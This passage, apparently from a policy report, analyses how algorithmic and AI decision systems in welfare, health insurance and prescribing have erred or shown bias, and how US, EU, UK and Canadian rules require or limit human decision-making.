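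Tammy Dobbs, whose case Huq mentions, has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. According to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), a nurse had given her the maximum of 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 the software gave her 32, although her condition had not improved. A state review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said that many others had gained hours, but did not release figures on how large the gains or losses were.

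Some of the trouble came from the design. Some people lost dozens of hours a month if they scored 3 instead of 4 on one of a handful of items. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Other problems came from the software vendor, which installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. This left about 19 percent of recipients worse off. Brant Fries, who developed the formula, denied that this was an error, since New York used the same version. The vendor admitted a separate coding mistake involving cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

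Nobody at the agency noticed the error. During a federal trial, Fries himself worked out the category of one recipient, Ethel Jacobs, and the state then admitted that it had used the wrong calculation. Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of no colleague who could. Appeals were little help for the same reason. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. Idaho had a similar problem with its home-care formula, and officials who heard appeals there would say that questioning the result was beyond their authority and expertise, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

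Arkansas defended the formula by saying that nurses' decisions had invited favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of this. The formula still depended on nurses to record the answers. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, said that the same people received wildly different scores at different assessments. Fries said that studies suggest this is rare.

Better sorting also could not have settled how much care each group needed. The state chose the hours of care for each group, and Legal Aid says the state admitted losing the data behind them. Fries had advised Arkansas to phase in any cuts and let staff adjust the results, but the state did neither.

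### What the courts decided and what came next

The rulings against the state concerned what it had told people, not whether the algorithm was fair. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016), Jacobs won her claim that the state had not given her proper notice but lost her claim that its standards were impossible to ascertain. The state improved its letters and resumed using the algorithm.

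Seven recipients then sued in a state court, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. The judge temporarily stopped the cuts to their care, and the state's highest court upheld his order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017, Justia). In May 2018 the judge barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he did so because the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change.

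Legal Aid argued that nurses could go back to making the decisions. But an official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees both programmes, wrote that CMS would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in June 2018. De Liban replied that nurses had used their discretion until 2016 and that federal rules did not require an algorithm. By then the state had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments.

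The state had also tried to restore the formula by emergency rule, and the judge held it in contempt for doing so. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed that finding, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). In 2019 Arkansas adopted a new algorithmic assessment, and De Liban told The Markup that it removed about 30 percent of previously eligible people from the programme.

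Under a default of human decision, the state would have had to test the formula before applying it to recipients, and testing might well have exposed the coding mistakes. But the default also needs a human process that the agency can legally use. If a programme's funder refuses to pay for professional judgment, people could be left waiting with no one to decide their cases.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

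Correct code would have fixed some of the faults in Arkansas, but it would not have helped with the commercial model that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. US health systems used the model to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

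The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital who had received scores:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The third shows that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, barriers to getting treatment and discrimination by doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost, and a model that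 predicted cost more accurately would reproduce this gap more closely.

The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and 17.7 percent of them were Black. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. In the simulation, the Black share rose to 46.5 percent. This widely quoted figure describes an ideal selection that a hospital could not have reached just by installing a better model.

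A more practical test was to train new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding high-cost patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model.

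Doctors helped decide who joined the programme but corrected very little of the bias. They received information about every patient above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each score band would have given 26.9 percent. Changing what the algorithm predicted did far more to reduce the bias than adding a clinician's review. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, however, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgment.

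A fairness standard therefore also has to name the outcome that a model must predict.

### Laws that let software approve but not deny

Health insurers make a narrower decision, whether a treatment that a doctor has requested is medically necessary. They call this utilisation review, or prior authorisation when the doctor needs the insurer's approval before treatment. California regulated the use of software in these reviews with SB 1120, which was enacted in September 2024 and took effect in January 2025.

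The law covers health plans, disability insurers and their contractors. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), only a licensed physician or other health professional may determine medical necessity, and no AI, algorithm or other software tool may "deny, delay, or modify" care based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. Software must also use the patient's own clinical information and not just general datasets, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

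The ban on software does not mention approval, so an insurer could read the law as allowing software to approve a routine request at once, as long as a clinician makes any denial. The separate clause about who determines medical necessity might support a stricter reading. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *CA SB1120* required a physician to supervise AI tools that informed decisions to approve, modify or deny requests.

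Because the ban also covers "delay", a California insurer could not get around it by letting software leave patients waiting. This makes it stronger than a rule against refusals alone, such as AllotNet's.

California's Department of Managed Health Care and Insurance Commissioner can impose administrative penalties. A wilful violation of the state's main health plan law is also a crime (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). But a signed denial does not show how the clinician reached the decision, and a regulator needs to know that to tell whether the clinician made it.

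Texas legislators considered weaker wording in 2025. As introduced, *S.B. No. 815* would have barred reviewers from using an AI-based algorithm as "the sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care. It would also have let only clinicians determine medical necessity. California's phrase "in whole or in part" is harder to evade, because an insurer cannot comply by pointing to one other factor. Green's criticism of rules against "solely" automated decisions applies to the Texas phrase.

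The usual reason for treating approvals and denials differently is that the errors do different harm. A wrong approval normally costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave someone in pain or without treatment, and that person then has to recognise the mistake and appeal while ill. Automating approvals may also leave clinicians more time for doubtful cases. The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) cites reports of insurers using AI to deny necessary care. The association sponsored the bill and represents doctors, who have their own interest in keeping these decisions, but that interest does not remove the difference in harm.

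The rule can still produce unequal denials. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 equally justified requests. Software approves 800 from the first group and 600 from the second, and sends the rest to clinicians, who deny 20 percent of them. The first group gets 40 denials and the second gets 80. Clinicians made every denial and treated both groups' requests alike, but the second group was denied twice as often because the software approved fewer of its requests. A regulator would need to compare the software's approvals for each group as well as the clinicians' denials.

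The distinction between approving and refusing care also doesn't hold when an agency divides a limited amount of care. The decision to give Dobbs 32 hours both approved those hours and refused the other 24 she used to have.

### A clinician's signature and nH Predict

If a rule lets software approve care but not deny it, an insurer could comply on paper by having clinicians sign whatever denials the software recommends. A doctor who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to read a medical record.

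A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group may reveal how much judgment clinicians exercised in one large system. The families of two deceased patients sued in 2023, alleging that the insurer and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over.

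The program reportedly compares a patient's age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million others, then estimates how long the patient will need care after hospital. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* relays this description and notes that no public statistics exist on the program's accuracy. UnitedHealth calls the tool "a guide", but the news organisation STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

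One percent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. Such a target would leave almost no room for clinical judgment if it applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, a clinician could extend one patient's stay only if other patients left early. Either way, staff would have a reason to follow the program apart from automation bias.

The often-quoted claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 percent of the time is based on the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. If ten of 1,000 denied patients appeal and nine win, the reversal rate is 90 percent, but nobody has checked the other 990 denials. In Arkansas, the reversal rate understated the errors. Fewer than 5 percent of those appeals succeeded at a time when coding faults were affecting hundreds of people. An agency should not use its reversal rate as an error rate, because it can be too high or too low.

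In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose a wide range of material about its claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The parties were still preparing evidence in September, when the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The most useful records would show how long clinicians spent on each case, how often they departed from the projection and what happened to those who did. Regulators could require insurers to report this information routinely, so that patients would not have to sue to get it.

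### Medicare's WISeR model

On 1 January 2026, CMS began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies hired by CMS review requests for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial is due to last until the end of 2031. CMS puts wasteful care at 25 percent of US health spending.

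CMS says that a licensed clinician, not the technology, recommends non-payment, according to HCC Buddy's trade blog article *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026). This is the same asymmetry as California's, in a public programme. But the clinician's independence is doubtful because of how the companies earn money. If a hospital treats a patient without requesting approval first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and CMS states that the company may receive a payment for each such review that ends in a denial. A quality adjustment affects the amount and could discourage careless denials, but the basic incentive still favours denial.

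DLA Piper (2026) warns that earlier Medicare audits with contingency fees led to denials and a large backlog of appeals. It also points out that a hospital can appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim. A patient whose hospital will not take that financial risk may get neither the treatment nor an appeal.

Evidence from the first year is limited. The *Snapshot Report* from the Office of Senator Cantwell uses data from 16 Washington hospitals and finds that patients are waiting longer for care. Cantwell opposes the model, and waiting times do not show whether reviewers denied the right requests. In June, the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) asked CMS for each state's figures on approvals, denials, dismissals and appeals. Those figures would help, but testing for fairness would also require results by patient group and an independent check of a sample of decisions.

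Since June 2026, WISeR has let doctors and hospitals with an average approval rate of at least 80 percent skip review for a year, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). Reviewers' decisions determine that rate, so a provider whose patients they unfairly denied would find it harder to qualify.

Congress may end the trial. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that Congress could overturn. HCC Buddy reported in July that a Senate resolution to overturn it was awaiting action. The Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, a bill from December 2025, would prohibit WISeR and future trials of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, including those that do not use AI.

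### Utah's staged approval of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a human default that requires less review as an AI system builds a track record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the state's pilot with the health technology company Doctronic, which uses AI to renew routine prescriptions. Physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can prescribe by itself. Reviewers then check about 10 percent of its prescriptions at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by drug class is sensible because a good record with one kind of medicine is weak evidence of how the AI will perform with another.

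The first stage is decision support, because no treatment goes ahead without the physician's approval. From the 101st patient, the decisions are fully automated, and the physician may discover a mistake only after the patient has started treatment. After the 500th patient, no physician will look at most cases.

Here the clinician's check applies to approvals, whereas under SB 1120 it applies to denials. The two rules are consistent if the aim is to have a clinician check decisions where an error would hurt the patient. An insurer harms patients mainly by refusing care, but a prescriber can also harm them by renewing a drug they should no longer take.

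Reaching a certain number of renewals is evidence of quality only if someone has decided what results the system must achieve along the way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office and the relevant regulator must approve a pilot's benchmarks before signing an agreement, which the state then publishes. This resembles the stated standard that a non-automation default requires. The office also says the Utah Medical Board, which licenses doctors, has raised concerns about the supervision of prescribing pilots.

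Reviewing the first 250 renewals in a class is better suited to finding common errors than errors that affect one group of patients more than others. If physicians found no serious mistakes in those 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be about 1.2 percent, because a system with that rate would produce 250 clean cases in a row about one time in 20. If only 25 of the renewals were for patients who spoke little English, the AI's error rate for that group could, by the same reasoning, be about 11 percent.

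The random sample could gradually fill this gap, but only if reviewers record each patient's language and check extra cases from small groups. They would also need to review renewals the AI refused, since a sample of prescriptions alone would miss patients it wrongly turned away.

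## The GDPR's limit on automated decisions and the UK's departure from it

Unlike Utah's pilot, where the AI's track record determines how much a doctor has to check, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions about people even if the system is demonstrably fair. It also lifts the restriction on grounds that have little to do with fairness.

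### What Article 22 prohibits

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained the rule in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions, all of which must hold before Article 22 applies:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court reads it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
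2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict such things as someone's health, reliability or economic situation.
3. The decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples of automated decisions that count include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

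The second condition excludes most of the tools that judges and caseworkers use, because an official makes the final decision. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, advised in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture by an official does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

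Article 22 is worded as a person's right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It is therefore the form of a right to a human decision that comes closest to excluding machines. If software refuses the woman with the outdated register entry in breach of Article 22, the refusal is unlawful even before she complains, although someone still has to notice the breach.

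The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if:

- this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

The second exception matters most to public authorities. A welfare claim is not a contract, and consent means little if someone who withholds it could lose their income. A ministry that wants software to refuse benefits therefore needs a law, such as the rules Finland brought into force in 2023.

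An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automated decision instead, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the CJEU held that they must include the same three rights. The law must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

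The GDPR therefore requires the organisation responsible to be able to show that it processes data fairly and accurately, but fairness does not determine whether a person must decide. Article 22 doesn't specify a measure of fairness, the groups to compare or the largest acceptable gap between them, and it doesn't require anyone to approve the evidence before the system starts deciding claims. An agency with no authorising law has to keep a person in charge even if its system is well tested. Another agency may automate under a general promise to prevent discrimination, without having compared error rates between any groups.

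A legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects the rule with human dignity and protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. This rationale would explain why passing a fairness test does not lift the ban. It is harder to reconcile with the exceptions, since a claimant is still the object of a machine's decision even when parliament has approved the machine.

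### When a score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients decided whether to sign contracts.

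The CJEU rejected this division of labour. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA would not owe one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

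SCHUFA's scoring was therefore lawful only if one of the exceptions applied. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

The same reasoning could apply to a public agency that buys risk scores from a vendor and nearly always acts on them. It might even cover a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check if staff investigated almost everyone it flagged and the investigation itself significantly affected those people. It is less certain to apply to an agency that runs its own software, because the CJEU relied partly on the gap in protection that arises when one organisation produces the score and another makes the final decision.

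It is also difficult to prove that an official draws strongly on a score, because the official might have made the same decision without it. In Dane County, the commissioner agreed with the algorithm nearly as often without seeing its recommendation as after seeing it. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score might also have refused many of them anyway. The CJEU could accept the German court's finding about banks, but a court examining a welfare office would ideally compare similar cases decided with and without the score, and few offices collect that evidence.

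### The right to an explanation

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet did not tell her enough about how it had reached the result. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked what this requires in practice.

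The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not achieve this. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help.

An agency using a rule engine could tell the benefit claimant that she would have qualified if the register had not listed her former partner. If it used a statistical model, several different changes might reverse the result, and the agency would have to choose which to mention. The requirement to explain the principles actually applied is also strict, and if Cox is right, even good judges would often fail to meet it.

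A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. National law may not create a blanket exemption for trade secrets. These rules offer more protection than Eric Loomis had against the secret COMPAS formula.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that Article 22 covers. If a caseworker makes the final decision, the woman may still be entitled to reasons under ordinary administrative law, but she cannot count on learning how the software treated her data. An agency that adds a human reviewer can avoid both the prohibition and the duty to explain the algorithm.

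### Germany's rule for administrative acts

Germany's general rule for public authorities is stricter than Article 22 because it depends on the kind of judgment a decision needs. Section 35a, added to the Administrative Procedure Act in 2017, covers administrative acts, meaning binding official decisions in individual cases. An authority may issue one entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of judgment in applying the legal criteria. A permit that officials may grant or refuse as they see fit therefore cannot be decided entirely by machine, however accurately software could predict their answer.

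Social benefits have a separate provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. An agency may automate a benefit decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also consider relevant facts the claimant has supplied that the automated procedure would miss. If the woman wrote on her form that her partner had moved out, the agency could not ignore this just because its software had no field for it.

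Neither provision requires agencies to compare errors between groups. The bar on discretion would also have given little protection against a scheme like Robodebt, because officials have no choice over the amount when they calculate a debt. The duty to consider what the claimant says would have helped more, but only for people who replied.

### The fine against Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, largely for breaking Article 22. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The authority also found that Uber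 had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

The CNIL, the French data protection authority that had received the complaints, explains the legal reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). The deactivations counted as automated decisions because no person took part, and they affected drivers significantly because drivers could not earn money on the platform while Uber blocked their accounts. This reasoning does not depend on whether the fraud checks or ratings were accurate or biased.

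Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber says its policies include human review and calls the fine disproportionate. It has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The case shows that a regulator is prepared to enforce Article 22 at great cost to a company. It does not settle how much review is enough, because the Dutch authority found no review at all. Article 22 would be harder to enforce against an agency whose staff had signed every decision. Enforcement was also slow. The French authority received the complaint in 2020, and a driver who lost an account in 2018 waited eight years for a decision that is still under appeal.

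### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *Beyond Simplification*, a paper by the European digital rights network EDRi, objects to two of them. The first would change the article from a prohibition on automated decisions with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. The second would let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even when its staff could make the same decision. EDRi warns that automated decisions could become the norm in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

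A decision that meets the conditions would be lawful with or without the first change, but the new wording could decide a doubtful case because courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The second change would let a bank automate loan assessments even if it has staff who can do them, which a strict test of necessity would not allow.

Several member states opposed the recasting. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, says that the text keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But the compromise moved a version of the second change into a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts interpret a law. According to the recital, automation may count as necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made without it.

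For welfare offices and other public bodies, keeping the prohibition matters more than the easing of the contract exception, which they can rarely use. If the final law follows the April text on this point, they will still need legislation before they automate high-stakes decisions.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the following day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the next stage is a trilogue, in which the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission negotiate a common text. The existing Article 22 remains in force until an amendment becomes law.

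### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK has already made a change similar to the one that several EU governments resisted. After leaving the EU, it kept its own version of the GDPR, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have generally been free to fully automate significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards.

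Article 22C requires four of these. The organisation must:

- give people information about automated decisions it has made about them;
- enable them to make representations;
- enable them to obtain human intervention; and
- enable them to contest the decision.

The main remaining restriction concerns sensitive data. An agency may not fully automate a significant decision that uses health data, for example, unless the person has explicitly consented. Without consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest in using the data. This restriction would normally cover a decision about a disability benefit but not one about a claim that depends only on income and address, although a mistaken refusal could leave either claimant without money for rent.

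The UK text is clearer than the EU's about nominal reviewers because it defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. But Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to require a proper review of the file or to declare a brief check sufficient.

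The two systems also give agencies different reasons to add a nominal reviewer. An EU agency without an authorising law can use its software only if a person takes part, so it has a strong incentive to find someone to sign off on its decisions. A UK agency can usually admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards. The UK approach may therefore produce fewer sham reviews, which are among Green's main objections to oversight policies. However, it also lets a refusal take effect first, and the claimant then has to challenge it. A UK agency could still use a sham review to avoid informing people and handling their challenges, as long as nobody discovered it.

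The safeguards also depend on people knowing they have them. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people in the UK often do not know when AI affects them. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal position "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates regulation. One of its examples is prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. If prison staff make the decisions after meaningfully considering such a profile, Article 22C does not require anyone to tell the prisoner about it.

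### The duty to inquire before relying on AI

UK public law may fill part of this gap. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Samiul Huq (not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine) argues that officials already have a duty to look into the AI systems that advise them. He bases this on a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester.

Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary doubted that the council could finish the selection in time, judged its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

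One of the judges, Lord Diplock, asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could make an acceptable selection without them, so he had not informed himself properly before acting.

An official with an AI recommendation can be in a similar position, because she may not know whether the system works for cases like the one in front of her. Samiul Huq argues that if the recommendation materially influences the decision, a reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more an authority relies on the system, the more it should find out about it. This inquiry would apply to decision support, which Articles 22 and 22C both exclude when a person is meaningfully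 involved.

Under this duty, authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether this test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review when fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the ordinary test is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about its reliability may be central to a rational decision.

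Craig's doubt seems justified where fairness is concerned. An authority that had read a vendor's report on overall accuracy might persuade a court that its inquiries were rational, even if the report did not compare errors between groups. The claimant would have to show that the missing comparison was so important that deciding without it was irrational, and would probably have little access to the evidence. Under a non-automation default, the authority would have to produce the comparison before using the system.

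Courts also expect authorities with wide discretion to inform themselves especially well. The duty may therefore be most demanding for decisions that require a lot of judgment, and less demanding for routine benefit claims decided by fixed rules.

A caseworker with a full caseload cannot validate a statistical model, so the authority would have to do this centrally and tell staff about the system's weaknesses, as managers did in the Colorado child-protection trial. If courts accepted Samiul Huq's argument, the risk of losing a case might push authorities towards something like Green's institutional oversight. It is an open question, even among judges, whether the courts have suitable tools for this. In a lecture on AI and automated decisions, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, examined ways in which judicial review is not yet adequate for scrutinising such decisions.

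### One refusal under both systems

The differences are clearer if the woman with the outdated register entry receives the same refusal in three different ways. Her claim involves no health data or other sensitive information.

| How the agency reached the refusal | EU GDPR | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Software issued it without anyone looking | Unlawful unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards | Lawful if the agency provides the four safeguards |
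| A caseworker signed it after a glance | Probably the same as above, because the review was a token gesture | Probably the same as above, because there was no meaningful human involvement |
| A caseworker reconsidered the claim before deciding | Article 22 does not apply | Article 22C does not apply, but the duty to inquire may |

If software issues the refusal and no law authorises this, an EU agency has broken the prohibition, even if the software is right about nearly everyone. If a law does authorise it, the woman's position is much the same in the EU and the UK. She can explain that her partner has left, ask for a person to look at the case and challenge the result. Neither data protection rule automatically requires the agency to pay her the benefit while she waits.

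The caseworker's signature makes little difference in law, but in practice it makes a token review hard to detect, because the letter would look the same whether the caseworker had spent ten seconds or an hour on the claim. To prove that the review was token, the woman would need the same kind of internal records as the patients' families needed in the nH Predict case. If she proved it in the EU, the refusal would be unlawful unless a law authorised full automation. In the UK, she would have shown only that the agency owed her the safeguards, which it could then provide.

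In the UK she could also argue that the caseworker's reliance on the software breached the duty to inquire. The argument would be stronger if the agency knew that register entries were often out of date and had never checked how many wrong refusals resulted.

Proper reconsideration means that, before the refusal goes out, the caseworker notices the conflict, telephones her and feels free to reject the recommendation. A careful review after a complaint is one of the safeguards for an automated decision, but it does not make the original refusal a human decision.

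Even a caseworker who takes her time might trust the register and refuse the claim. In that case, Articles 22 and 22C would not help the woman, because a person really did make the decision. She could still rely on the rule in both versions of the GDPR that organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This applies to the address in the register whether a person or a machine uses it.

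## Canadian and US federal rules that tighten with risk

Article 22 of the GDPR has a single threshold, covering only decisions that significantly affect someone. Canada's federal government sorts automated systems into four levels and requires a person to make the final decision at the upper two. US federal rules require agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks certain safeguards, but they do not reserve any decisions for people.

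### How Canada assigns a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of a human decision-maker. Unlike Article 22, it therefore applies to decision support, including a score or summary that an official reads before deciding.

Before putting a system into use, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The calculation has three steps:

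1. The points for risk add up to a raw score.
2. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw score.
3. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Up to 25 percent is Level I, 26 to 50 percent is Level II, 51 to 75 percent is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53 percent of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system drops to Level II, where software may decide alone. Departments earn many of these points for following procedures, such as having a documented process to test data for bias, so a department could avoid the human decision requirement without showing that its system treats people fairly.

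The level is also an imperfect measure of what is at stake. A system with the worst possible answers to every question about the decision and its impact would score 60 points, or 36 percent, which is only Level II. To reach Level III, it would need about 25 more points from questions about the project, the technology and the data. Many high-stakes systems would probably get them, but partly for reasons unrelated to the harm a mistake could do.

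Staff who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it means that an unknown risk is scored as low. Under a non-automation default, an unknown risk would instead be a reason not to automate.

### What each level requires

The April 2023 text of the directive includes these duties:

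| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | Only a person | Only a person |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
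| Special approval | None | None | Department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for human decisions at Levels III and IV. It proposed that departments record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems. A senior official would also have to approve a summary of how the system is fair and submit it before launch. That is close to a burden of proof, but the draft does not specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap is acceptable. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the adopted changes more generally, as improvements to transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring.

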